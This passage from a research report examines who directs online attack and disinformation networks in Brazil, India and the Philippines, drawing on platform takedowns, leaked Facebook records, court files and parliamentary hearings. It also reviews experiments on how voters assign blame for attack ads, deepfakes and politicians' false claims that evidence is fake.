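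Graphika's analysis supports Facebook's description of the content but doesn't show who organised the network. Facebook published no log-in records or messages to support the link to Gabunada, so readers have to weigh the company's word against his denial. It did report that the network's advertisements were paid for in Philippine pesos, Saudi riyals and US dollars, and that the first ran in January 2014, more than two years before Duterte's election. The riyals could have come from a supporter among the many Filipinos working in Saudi Arabia, and the early date may mean that some of the pages began with a different purpose.

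In Brazil, Facebook linked the network to people associated with the Social Liberal Party, for which Jair Bolsonaro had won the presidency, and to employees in the offices of Bolsonaro, his sons Eduardo and Flávio, and two state legislators, Alana Passos and Anderson Moraes. The network included fake reporters and pages posing as news outlets, and posted criticism of journalists and political opponents. Facebook found no evidence that the politicians had run the accounts. WIC News' *Facebook takes down false accounts linked to Brazilian President Jair Bolsonaro* reported that Gleicher told journalists the company could see the offices' employees taking part, but not whether their superiors had directed them.

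DFRLab had access to 80 of the original 88 items before Facebook removed them, because it was working with the company to monitor election interference. In *Facebook removes inauthentic network linked to Bolsonaro allies* (2020), DFRLab connected an anonymous Instagram page with 492,000 followers to Tercio Arnaud Tomaz, an adviser in the president's office, whose email address was in the page's source code. DFRLab also noticed that the page often posted during working hours, which could mean that the public was paying for the work. Arnaud's monthly salary of about $2,400 was more than the whole network had spent on advertising, so tracing only the advertising payments would have missed the main cost. The article includes no reply from Arnaud.

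DFRLab initially could not confirm the link to Flávio Bolsonaro's office because the accounts were already gone when it looked, and Facebook's statement was the only evidence until DFRLab published *Investigation reveals link between Flávio Bolsonaro advisor and 2020 Facebook takedown* (2021). DFRLab also found links to a former employee of a third son, Carlos Bolsonaro, and to an employee of a São Paulo legislator, Coronel Nishikawa. Facebook had not mentioned either link. Brazilian investigators later obtained some of Facebook's data.

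Reuters' *Brazil's Bolsonaro calls Facebook action suspending aides' accounts 'persecution'* (2020) reports that Jair Bolsonaro called the removal "persecution" and complained that Facebook had spared his left-wing opponents. Moraes told Congresso em Foco that Facebook had removed the profile of a real person who worked in his office, and called the decision absurd and arbitrary. But a real person can also run extra accounts, and DFRLab connected one of Moraes's employees and her boyfriend to 13 accounts under variations of their names. Another deputy told Congresso em Foco that they had never asked anyone to create a fake profile and could not answer for what former staff had posted.

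If the work was part of the employees' jobs, politicians' offices carried it out themselves. If the employees acted on their own initiative, the closest match on Healey's scale is "rogue-conducted". Log-in records could show whether someone used an office computer, but not who gave the instructions.

### Sophie Zhang's evidence from India

Some of the most revealing company records on India became public without Facebook's consent. Zhang joined Facebook in 2018 to work on fake likes, comments and shares, and tracked political networks in her spare time. Facebook fired her in 2020, citing poor performance. In 2022, after waiting about six months for permission to testify to an Indian parliamentary committee, she gave Indian news organisations redacted screenshots of internal discussions. The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* (2022)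 describes them in the most detail. The networks predate generative AI tools and mostly promoted politicians instead of abusing anyone, but the discussions show how Facebook responded when its records pointed to a member of parliament.

In early December 2019 Zhang reported three networks, two supporting Congress politicians and one supporting BJP leaders. On 10 December she added a fourth, which was boosting posts by Vinod Sonkar, the BJP member of parliament for Kaushambi in Uttar Pradesh. On 19 December Facebook locked the accounts in the first three networks until their users proved their identity. Zhang then pointed out that her colleagues had forgotten the fourth.

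The next day a manager asked whether everyone was comfortable acting against the network, because one account, Sonkar's own, carried the tags "Government Partner" and "High Priority Indian". The tags came from cross-check, a system that gives prominent users an extra review before Facebook enforces its rules against them. Zhang wrote that the network was very probably tied to Sonkar's staff, "if not the MP himself", according to The News Minute's *Facebook found fake accounts linked to BJP MP’s account*. She proposed removing the fake accounts and leaving Sonkar's alone. She asked for action five times between 19 December and 3 February. In August 2020 she noted that the team had sought policy approval for a removal but never received it.

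Published accounts give different numbers, partly because they describe different dates:

| Network | Accounts reported | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congress in Punjab, later also the AAP in Delhi | 526, more than 800, or 1,090 | 526 is the December 2019 figure; the network then returned with new accounts and passed 800 by February 2020; 1,090 is probably a running total |
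| Congress, region not given | 51 | None |
| BJP, region not given | 65 | None |
| Sonkar | About 50, or 54 | The first figure is rounded |

The number of networks varies too. Zhang had found four by mid-December 2019. In January 2020, some accounts from the Punjab network began to support the AAP before the Delhi election, and counting these as a separate network gives five. This explains why she told NDTV that Facebook had removed four of the five networks.

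The AAP accounts posed as admirers of Modi who would vote for Arvind Kejriwal locally. Zhang suggested that different parties might unknowingly have hired the same marketing firm. She did not name the politicians who benefited from three of the five networks, because she had no evidence directly connecting them to the networks. Even with access to Facebook's data, she told The Caravan, "in most cases we do not truly know" whether a beneficiary was involved.

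There are innocent explanations for the delay over Sonkar. A manager said the specialists were busy with unrest over India's new citizenship law. On 7 January one specialist noted that the case did not appear to involve politically motivated coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so a colleague could close it. Facebook may also have wanted stronger proof before acting on evidence that implicated an elected politician.

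Facebook's handling of similar evidence about Congress makes these explanations less convincing. On 7 February an investigator linked fake accounts to the people managing the pages of three Punjab politicians, Arun Dogra, Sunder Sham Arora and Balwinder Singh Laddi. Zhang says Shivnath Thukral, a senior Facebook policy executive in India, approved action within about eight hours. Meta told ThePrint that this claim about Thukral was wrong and that India's policy team was not the only team with input into such decisions. Facebook had also removed a pro-BJP network in December, so the documents don't support the claim that it protected the BJP in every case. They are more consistent with reluctance to act against a sitting member of the ruling party, although one case does not establish a policy.

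The camps of all four named politicians denied using fake accounts. Sonkar did not respond to The Caravan. When ThePrint called the number on his parliamentary page, the person who answered said Sonkar's team managed one verified page and used no fake accounts. A son of Laddi and associates of Dogra and Arora gave similar answers. Arora and Laddi had joined the BJP by the time the documents came out.

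Facebook changed its explanation of how it had handled the Sonkar accounts. It first told The Guardian that it had put most of them through identity checks and had permanently removed some by early 2020. When the newspaper pointed to the internal documents, the company said it had removed some in May 2020 and was monitoring the others. Later it said a specialist team had reviewed the accounts, and that the few that did not qualify for removal were inactive. Meta said in 2022 that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its work. A source associated with the company told ThePrint that it had found no "conclusive evidence" that Sonkar was involved. That may be true, since Zhang thought a relative or employee with access to his account could have been responsible. But the fake accounts broke the rules whoever ran them, so doubt about Sonkar's involvement was a poor reason to leave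 them active.

### Who can check the companies

The companies decide which cases the public hears about. Facebook announced the Philippine and Brazilian removals itself, but a former employee made Sonkar's name public. Facebook also had money at stake in India, one of its largest markets. The BJP was the biggest buyer of political and social advertising on Facebook there between February 2019 and August 2020, spending about 46 million rupees, according to figures The Caravan cites from The Indian Express. Facebook therefore had a motive to avoid a quarrel with the party, but that doesn't prove the motive decided the Sonkar case.

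OpenAI has a different conflict of interest. Its threat reports advertise its ability to catch misuse, and in "Tech and Tariffs" it investigated a network that was attacking OpenAI itself with false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. The published cases also can't show which party uses AI most, because operators who use other tools will not appear in OpenAI's records. The High Five case could make pro-Marcos firms look more active than pro-Duterte ones when they were only easier for OpenAI to catch.

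Outsiders can sometimes check some of a company's claims. In August 2026 OpenAI accused the Burke Institute, which presents itself as a think tank, of being part of a Russian influence campaign. Fortune (2026) contacted a writer listed on its website, who had not known the institute was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. Fortune's findings support OpenAI's complaint about false authorship, but they can't confirm who was using the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned, because only OpenAI has the records for them.

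## Police, parliamentary and court files

Facebook linked fake accounts to employees in the offices of Jair Bolsonaro and his sons, but could not tell whether anyone had instructed the employees. Police and courts can look for such instructions because they can seize phones, obtain bank records and question witnesses under oath. Brazil has used these powers against online attack networks for seven years. Most of the conduct in its largest cases did not involve generative AI, so the files show how chains of instruction work but not how common synthetic abuse is.

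### Brazil's "office of hate"

The "office of hate" is a nickname for a group of aides in Bolsonaro's presidential palace who, according to his critics, ran online attacks on opponents. In December 2019 Joice Hasselmann, a congresswoman, described the group to a parliamentary inquiry into fake news. One of the aides she named was Tércio Arnaud Tomaz, whom DFRLab later connected to an anonymous Instagram page. Hasselmann had been the government's leader in Congress until she fell out with Bolsonaro that October, so she had inside knowledge and a grudge. Bolsonaro denied that the office existed. The parliamentary inquiry ended without voting on a final report.

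The Supreme Court had opened its own inquiry on 14 March 2019, after threats and false stories about its justices. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who ran it, soon widened it to cover schemes that paid for mass attacks on the court. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *INQUÉRITO 4.781 DISTRITO FEDERAL* (2026), a decision from November 2026, lists the steps he took. He lifted bank and tax secrecy for people and companies suspected of financing the attacks, asked WhatsApp about phone numbers that those companies used, and ordered Twitter to hand over account holders' details. One search followed a post calling for the rape and murder of the justices' daughters.

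In May 2020 Moraes ordered searches of businesspeople and bloggers who supported Bolsonaro. He wrote that the evidence pointed to a possible criminal association, which witnesses called the "office of hate". Several of the targets denied funding any attacks.

The inquiry never led to a trial of the office of hate as such. After 57 volumes, the court said in its decision only that the material would, "in theory", reveal coordinated action against Brazil's institutions. The court's president, Edson Fachin, closed the inquiry on 9 November 2026, 2,797 days after it began and hours after prosecutors requested it (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Inquérito das fake news chega ao fim após 2.797 dias de controvérsias*). A week earlier he had closed eight linked investigations because prosecutors lacked evidence or had run out of time (Diário do Centro do Mundo, 2026, *Fachin arquiva investigações do inquérito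 das fake news após 7 anos*). Another 104 linked procedures await individual review, and Moraes keeps the criminal cases in which the court has already accepted charges (Giovanni, 2026, *Fim do inquérito das Fake News não encerra 104 procedimentos relacionados*).

A second inquiry, into "digital militias", produced more. Moraes opened it in July 2021, after prosecutors had asked him to close an earlier one into anti-democratic demonstrations. It led to the investigation of the attempted coup and to a plea deal with Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's former aide-de-camp. Cid said that the palace aides answered to Carlos Bolsonaro, the president's son. Carlos Bolsonaro had told police in 2020 that he never used automated accounts. Cid received a two-year sentence in return for his cooperation, which is a reason to check his account against documents before relying on it. Moraes was still overseeing the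 digital militias inquiry in September 2026, according to *Sem inquérito das fake news, Moraes continua com casos* (Maia, 2026).

### Messages from inside the intelligence agency

Seized messages supplied the best evidence of instructions. Prosecutors alleged that a clandestine cell had worked inside ABIN, Brazil's intelligence agency, under its then director, Alexandre Ramagem. In *Sustentação oral* (2025), their speech at the trial of seven people accused of spreading disinformation for the coup plot, prosecutors said that members of the cell used the agency's tools to research opponents, wrote false stories about them, and passed the stories to fake profiles and co-opted real accounts to spread. They said this kept the politicians who benefited at a distance from the crimes, so that they could deny involvement.

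Marcelo Bormevet, a federal police officer, gave the instructions to Giancarlo Gomes Rodrigues, a soldier who worked under him. On the morning of 5 August 2021, after a YouTuber had said that an aide to Supreme Court justice Luís Roberto Barroso was under investigation, Bormevet wrote to Rodrigues that they had to go after the aide. Rodrigues checked that he had understood, and Bormevet replied "Exactly". The exchange lasted about six minutes. In another message, one of the men suggested dropping material into "the crazies' group". According to another message, if others published a story, the two of them could then work on it.

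Unlike follower lists and posting times, these messages show who chose the target and that the men expected outsiders to spread the material. The outsiders may not have known that it came from a government agency. Someone who interviewed them might have concluded, correctly, that nobody had paid or instructed them.

Log-in records supported the messages. The agency had a tool called FirstMile, which shows where a mobile phone is. Rodrigues's account ran 887 searches on it, an average of more than one a day over the two years the agency used it. A witness called by Rodrigues's own defence said that each member of the team had their own password, which makes it less likely that someone else ran the searches.

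The evidence about Ramagem and Bolsonaro is less direct. Investigators found a three-page file, created three days before the exchange about Barroso's aide, on a company that made some of Brazil's voting machines. Ramagem admitted requesting the research and said it had confirmed no suspicions. According to a second file, titled "Good morning President", a trusted technical group was studying the voting machines. This file is evidence that Ramagem meant to report to Bolsonaro, but its presence on a computer does not show that he sent it. The exchange about the aide contains no order from either man.

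Prosecutors did not need such an order. They argued that members of a criminal organisation answer for crimes committed for its purposes, even if they do not know who the victim will be or which crime will follow. That is much looser than the International Court of Justice's test in the Nicaragua case, which required control of the particular operation. But Brazil's law on criminal organisations covers groups of at least four people with a division of tasks, and generally only crimes that carry more than four years in prison, so it would not normally cover a campaign of insults. Prosecutors could use it here because they tied the false stories to a coup.

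On 21 October 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict all seven defendants. Six received sentences of 13 to 17 years. The seventh, Carlos Rocha, whose institute had questioned the voting machines, received seven and a half years, as Correio Braziliense's *Brasília-DF* (2025) reports. Justice Luiz Fux voted to acquit everyone, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the intercepted messages were private opinions, even if mistaken ones. The argument about private opinions is stronger for complaints to a friend about the election than for an official's instructions to a subordinate about whom to attack.

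In July 2026, according to Revedilho (2026), in *Arquivamento Abin Paralela*, Moraes closed the separate police case on the "parallel ABIN" for Bolsonaro and Ramagem because the court had already tried them over the same facts in the coup case, in which it convicted both. He also closed it for the agency's current leaders, who serve under Lula, because the police had made only generic accusations against them. He sent the remaining suspects, including Carlos Bolsonaro, to an ordinary federal court. Police describe Carlos Bolsonaro as the organiser of the cell's communications. When they formally accused him in 2025, he suggested that the timing had to do with the 2026 election.

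| Case | What investigators alleged | What a court has found | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news inquiry | A funded network attacked the Supreme Court | No verdict on the office of hate | Closed on 9 November; 104 linked procedures under review |
| Digital militias inquiry | Organised groups attacked democracy online | No verdict on the inquiry as a whole; it led to the coup case | With Moraes in September |
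| "Disinformation nucleus" trial | Seven people made and spread false stories for the coup plot | All seven guilty, by 4–1 | Convictions from October 2025 |
| Parallel ABIN case | State employees spied on opponents and supplied attack material | Two alleged members of the cell were among the seven convicted | Closed for Bolsonaro, Ramagem and the agency's current leaders; others sent to a federal court |

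If the convictions are right, state employees executed the attacks, in Nyst and Monaco's terms. The courts have not settled whether Carlos Bolsonaro directed them.

### Prize money and an anonymous satire page

Pablo Marçal, who posted the forged medical report in São Paulo's 2024 mayoral race, could also reach a large audience without giving orders. Followers cut his videos into short clips and posted them from their own accounts, and the clips with the most views could win cash prizes. As with the influencers whom Ong and Cabañes interviewed, nobody had to ask for insults if insults drew the most views. The clips did not depend on generative AI, but the same contest could easily reward people for making fakes.

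The party of Tabata Amaral, one of Marçal's rivals, complained to the electoral courts. A judge suspended his main profiles in August 2024, and in April 2025 barred him from elected office for eight years and fined him 420,000 reais. The regional electoral court upheld the ban that December. Marçal denied breaking the rules and called the suspension persecution.

Marçal's misconduct was organising the rewards, so the case against him did not depend on proving that he had approved a particular clip. Liability fell on him instead of on thousands of followers. Prizes also leave evidence that unpaid support does not, such as published rules, lists of winners and payments.

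In 2026 a page called "Brasil Sátira do Poder" ("Brazil, Satire of Power") posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro with Daniel Vorcaro, the former banker at the centre of a scandal over Banco Master. Justice André Mendonça of the Superior Electoral Court ordered the video's removal. The OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro*, a short AI-written summary, describes the video as harmful misinformation that broke electoral rules but doesn't name anyone the court held liable. The court could order the removal without knowing who made the video, and Flávio's opponents may have had nothing to do with it.

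Identifying the person responsible is much easier when a politician posts from a personal account. Nobody had to trace an operator when Flávio's party took Lindbergh Farias, a Workers' Party congressman, to the same court over an Instagram post that it called illegal early campaigning against Flávio. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE, 2026) granted part of the party's request.

### India: arrests at the first link

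In April 2018 an early deepfake, a pornographic video with the face of the journalist Rana Ayyub, began to spread on WhatsApp. Ayyub, a Muslim critic of the Modi government, had been speaking out about the rape and murder of a Muslim girl in Kathua, in Jammu and Kashmir. She later wrote that a source in the BJP had sent her the video to warn her that it was circulating, and that a fan page supporting the party had shared it. This does not show that the party made it. Delhi police took up her complaint but told her in 2020 that they had not identified the culprits and were closing the case.

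Police had more success with the apps that "auctioned" Muslim women, which used ordinary photographs instead of AI-generated ones. Sulli Deals appeared in July 2021 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Bulli Bai followed on 1 January 2022. Mumbai police made the first arrests within days of the second app. Delhi police then arrested Niraj Bishnoi, a student whom they accused of creating Bulli Bai, and Aumkareshwar Thakur, whom they accused of creating Sulli Deals. Delhi police had opened the Sulli Deals case six months earlier without arresting anyone, so their failure to find Thakur sooner was probably not technical.

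A Delhi court granted both men bail in March 2022, noting that they were first-time offenders. The arrests and charges do not prove guilt. Police described the suspects as young people who had met in online groups, including the hardline "trad" scene that Udupa and Gerold studied. Mumbai police said some had used Sikh-sounding names on Twitter to make it look as if Sikhs were responsible.

Police announced no sponsor in any of these cases. In Ayyub's case they never identified the first person in the chain, so they had nobody to question about a sponsor. In the auction cases they had suspects and devices, and could have looked for payments or contact with party workers, but they released information only about the creators and their online circle. Police have little reason to look for a sponsor once they have found whoever wrote the code, because the offence doesn't require one.

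Political bias does not easily explain why police found no sponsor for the auctions. Delhi police answer to the national government, which the BJP leads, so it is reasonable to suspect them. But Mumbai police at the time answered to a state government run by the BJP's opponents, who would have gained from finding a link to the party.

### The Philippine House hearings

Three committees of the Philippine House of Representatives began joint hearings on online disinformation on 4 February 2025, a day before the House impeached Vice President Sara Duterte. The committees summoned dozens of vloggers, many of them supporters of the Dutertes. Some stayed away, and a group asked the Supreme Court to stop the hearings, arguing that they threatened free speech. At a hearing in March, several vloggers apologised for posts they could not substantiate.

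The main allegation about money came from Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who led an earlier House investigation into drugs and offshore gambling. He suggested that people in those industries were paying for attacks on lawmakers. He had been a target of the attacks himself, and naming a likely source of money is not evidence that anyone was paid.

Some of the most specific testimony was about who had planned a video rather than who had paid for it. In April the vlogger Vicente "Pebbles" Cunanan told the committees that Harry Roque, formerly Rodrigo Duterte's spokesperson, had talked at a 2024 dinner in Hong Kong about a coming video that would damage President Marcos. The video appeared to show Marcos taking drugs, and the government called it fake. Roque denied being behind it. Cunanan testified under oath and had belonged to the same camp as Roque, but his account would need support from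 messages or other guests at the dinner.

Philippine lawmakers could question vloggers but had no easy way to check what they said about their income. Philippine law keeps bank deposits secret except in a few situations, such as when the depositor consents, in an impeachment, or under a court order in a bribery case. An ordinary hearing on disinformation is not an exception. In Brazil, Moraes could order banks to disclose account records. Cash, favours and Facebook Stars, which Lanuza and colleagues found in Laoag, would be hard to trace even with bank records.

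### When the investigators have a side

Investigators and courts may be partisan, and critics have ample grounds to question the Brazilian inquiry. The Supreme Court was the victim, the investigator and the judge. Dias Toffoli, then its president, opened the inquiry without a request from prosecutors and assigned it to Moraes without the usual random draw. In April 2019 Moraes ordered the magazine *Crusoé* to take down a report about Toffoli, but reversed the order three days later after an outcry (Abrão, 2026, *STF arquiva inquérito das fake news após sete anos de polêmicas*). Within about a month of the inquiry's opening, prosecutors asked to close it, and Moraes refused.

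In February 2026 the bar association asked Fachin to end the inquiry. Jornal de Brasília's *PGR pede fim do inquérito das fake news* (2026) says that Moraes used the inquiry to target Bolsonaro's allies and build up influence. In September Fachin took it away from Moraes and, O Popular reports, suspended every investigation that might involve the court's own members, including one into Moraes's links with Vorcaro. Moraes has denied intervening on behalf of Vorcaro's bank. He had argued that a police report about him had to be dropped because prosecutors had asked for that. Gullino (2026) points out in *Posição de Moraes sobre pedido de arquivamento da PGR contrasta com entendimento* that Moraes had rejected the same kind of request in 2019.

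Ten of the court's eleven justices upheld the inquiry in 2020 while setting limits on it, according to Brasil de Fato. That is a weak defense of the court, since those justices were ruling on an investigation of attacks on themselves. A stronger defense is that in 2022 Moraes also brought the far-left Workers' Cause Party into the inquiry and blocked its accounts, which doesn't fit the claim that he pursued only Bolsonaro's camp.

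The coup plot convictions are easier to defend than the inquiry, because prosecutors brought the charges and the defendants could contest the evidence at trial. However, Moraes sat as a judge in the case even though prosecutors said some plotters had planned to kill him, and many legal systems would have asked him to step aside. But Fux, the one judge who sided with the defendants, treated the messages as opinions, not forgeries. Readers who distrust Moraes can therefore still rely on the wording and times of the messages, and disagree about whether the messages amount to a crime.

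The electoral court has ruled against both camps. It removed the fake of Flávio Bolsonaro with Vorcaro, then ordered Flávio to delete his own deepfake about one of Lula's sons (TARDE, *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios*, 2026). WHIO reports that it voted four to three not to punish Flávio for showing an AI-generated version of his father at a party convention. The court also ruled against Evandro Leitão, a Workers' Party candidate in Fortaleza, over a video in which Barack Obama and Taylor Swift seemed to support him (TSE, 2026). Rulings against both sides make crude bias less likely, but they don't show that the court is fair, because a fair court would rule against one side more often if that side broke the rules more often.

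The Philippine hearings are harder to defend on this point. Marcos's allies controlled the House, and most of the vloggers who attracted attention there supported his rivals. Seven years earlier, Ong and Cabañes had described a trade that served several camps, so the committees had reason to question influencers on Marcos's side as well. The vloggers' apologies are still evidence about their own posts, but the hearings can't show whether the Duterte camp used such people more than its opponents did.

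## Experiments on who gets the blame

A politician who denies responsibility for harassment also has to convince voters, most of whom will never read a court file. Experiments can test whether voters blame the politician by showing people the same attack, randomly varying one detail, such as who paid for it, and comparing how the groups rate the politicians involved. Some of the closest research is on political advertising in the United States, where outside groups that are legally separate from candidates can spend freely on attacking a candidate's opponents.

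### Attack advertisements by outside groups

Deborah Jordan Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Michael Murov ran an experiment on a large national sample of American adults, comparing attack advertisements sponsored by a candidate with those sponsored by an unknown independent group. In Dartmouth's *Faculty Forum* (2012), Brooks reports that the two kinds were equally persuasive, but that people penalised a candidate for sponsoring one. A candidate who leaves the attack to a group therefore hurts the opponent just as much and faces less backlash.

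In three experiments, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without consequence?*, showed participants a negative advertisement that was identical except for its sponsor. Candidates benefited when a party attacked for them, and benefited more when a group did. Dowling and Wichowsky conclude that the most likely reason is that many voters do not connect the candidate with the group's advertisement. If so, exposing the link would influence these voters much more easily than voters who already knew about it and excused the candidate anyway.

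Experiments on disclosure test how people respond when they learn more about the group behind an attack. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that participants supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who had funded an unknown group. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (2016), Dowling, Fowler and colleagues put the funding information in the advertisement itself. They paid 2,020 people on an online labour platform 40 cents each to read about an invented state senate race and watch a professionally made attack on the incumbent, Mike Erickson. Each participant saw one of seven versions, with about 290 people per version.

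Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version that Dowling and colleagues report. It fell least when his rival, James Cook, was the declared sponsor. When the advertisement came from a group called "USA Forward" and listed its biggest donors, including one who had given $3 million, about as many people kept supporting Erickson as when Cook was the sponsor. A line saying that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" had little effect. In similar experiments on American disclosure rules, Lesenyie also found that a disclosure naming only a veiled group usually worked no differently from no disclosure.

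The evidence for naming donors is limited. The share of participants who would vote for Erickson differed significantly between the version that named donors and the version with a disclaimer about secrecy, but not between the version that named donors and the one with no disclaimer. Only 16% of participants backed Erickson overall, which left little room for any disclaimer to make a difference. Dowling and colleagues also present ratings of Erickson and the group, but not of Cook, who gained from the attack, so disclosure may help the target without hurting the candidate who benefits. In the governor's case, readers who learn that a donor's company paid the marketing firm might trust the clip less but think no worse of the governor.

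These advertisements attacked a politician's voting record, which is mild compared with most of the abuse in India, Brazil and the Philippines. Open abuse may do more damage to the politician behind it. In two American experiments on primary elections, Hayes, Lawless and Kurtz found that a male candidate's attacks on a woman generally backfired when they invoked gender stereotypes, whether openly or by implication. If voters elsewhere react the same way, sexualised abuse of women is the attack politicians have most reason to leave to others.

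### Dismissing a true story as fake

A politician linked to an attack by reporters can still say that the evidence is fake. The "liar's dividend" is the support a politician keeps by falsely dismissing a true story this way. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The study used four politicians, two from each main party, and all had left politics, so it could not affect an election. Some participants read about the remark, and in two of the experiments others watched it on video. Participants then saw either a response that the researchers had written for the politician or no response. One response stressed how hard it is to know what is true amid so much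 misinformation, while another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues use a convention in which 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

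| Politician's response | Compared with | Written report | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake", stressing uncertainty | Silence | +0.17 | No significant effect |
| "Fake", blaming opponents | Silence | +0.21 | None in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |
| "Fake", stressing uncertainty | Apology | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Plain denial | Apology | No significant effect | Not tested |

In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. That share was 32% to 34% among those who saw either claim that the story was fake. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own side and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. But the other party's supporters typically moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" about supporting the politician, which would win few votes.

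People didn't always have to believe the claim for the politician to benefit. The first four experiments found little consistent change in whether participants believed the scandal. The fifth used a clearer question and found that belief in the scandal fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back, or for sharing their suspicion of the media. Fact-checking may remove the benefit, according to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research.

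Crying "fake" had weak results against video, which suggests that video is the greatest threat to a politician's deniability. But evidence linking a politician to harassment through intermediaries rarely comes as video. It usually reaches the public as a written report about an invoice, a leaked message or a former employee's account, and crying "fake" worked best against written reports. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio alone, the format of the Fortaleza recording that André Fernandes called a deepfake.

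Video evidence may also be weaker protection against false denials now. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth, and the fourth was the only one in which politicians benefited from denying a video. Both experiments took place before realistic AI video tools became widely available. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries more about people dismissing real material as fake than about people falling for fakes.

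People don't always believe a politician who claims that a recording is a deepfake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a damaging recording of him and others was an AI fake made by opponents. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his statement with reactions to a post about an actual deepfake. People distrusted both posts, but they distrusted Ardol's more. Their reasons included the source's reputation, whether the story suited their politics, and whether the recording was authentic. The study used social media reactions, so many other differences between the two posts could explain the result.

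None of these experiments tests the invented governor's denial. Like the Assam chief minister, the governor claims ignorance instead of dismissing true evidence as fake. The closest match is the plain denial in the table, which did no better than an apology. But it is much harder for politicians to convincingly deny their own recorded words than any link with an anonymous page.

### Do voters punish deceptive AI?

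*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) surveyed 1,199 Americans about fifteen ways campaigns use AI. Fake grassroots activity on social media was the most unpopular. About 76% said it worried them and 70% called it a violation of norms. Deepfakes attacking an opponent worried 72%, and 68% called them a violation. Judging by these results, a troll network should be a serious liability for any party that voters connect with it.

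The same researchers then tested whether disapproval makes people like a party less. They recruited 4,451 people, divided almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others about those by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party were more likely to see a violation of norms. But the information did not significantly change how much any group liked the party concerned, and further tests ruled out a substantial change.

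This finding is a problem for the theory that politicians delegate abuse to avoid losing votes. If voters forgive a party they know has used AI deceptively, hiding its role does little to protect its vote, though the party may still want to hide it from courts, platforms and foreign governments. However, Jungherr and colleagues measured liking for a whole party, and a voter can turn against one candidate without changing their opinion of the party. Participants also read short descriptions, which may provoke less anger than a video of a named victim.

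Disapproval did affect opinions about AI. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about deceptive campaigning supported an immediate halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. Some of the consequences of a party's conduct can therefore fall on AI companies and their users.

Individual candidates may be more vulnerable. In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about a thousand people advertisements for invented candidates, some with a notice that the makers had used AI. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when the notice appeared. In attack advertisements, the notice hurt the sponsor more than the target. Scott Brennen, who led the study, describes it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital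 political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

The two results can both be right. Viewers knew the invented candidates only from the advertisements, whereas Americans have had years to form a view of the Democrats and Republicans. An AI label may therefore hurt a little-known candidate for mayor more than a governor with loyal supporters. The label alone could also have done the damage. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that disclaimers raised mistrust even when the advertisement contained nothing made with AI. That research came from the foundation of a political consultants' association, whose members have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm.

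Labels seem to affect trust in the messenger more than belief in the message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans who read arguments about public policy. Labelling an argument as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the labels. Losing trust may matter little to an anonymous fan page, which has little reputation to lose. AY GRABE labelled the fake students in its video as AI-generated, and the video still reached millions of people.

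A video may also harm its target when viewers know it is fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. Older experiments suggest that the video format adds little. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that researchers tested 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 with a fictitious scandal about Elizabeth Warren and found deepfakes no more deceptive than fake news in other forms. Identifying the sponsor may settle who deserves blame, but it does not restore the target's reputation.

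Politicians don't always leave deepfakes to outside groups. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a recent American case in which the group Citizens for Sanity published a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic nominee for the US Senate. Days later, the official Senate Republicans account on X posted its own, in which an AI-generated Talarico read out old tweets. If party strategists expect as little punishment as Jungherr and colleagues found, that would explain why Senate Republicans posted the video themselves.

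### Applying American results to India, Brazil and the Philippines

The main experiments on sponsorship, denial and punishment all recruited Americans. Milazzo, who ran a campaign leaflet experiment in Britain, notes that earlier research found that the effects of negative campaigning depend heavily on the country and the message. Using the American results to predict how voters will respond in Assam, São Paulo or Cebu requires several assumptions.

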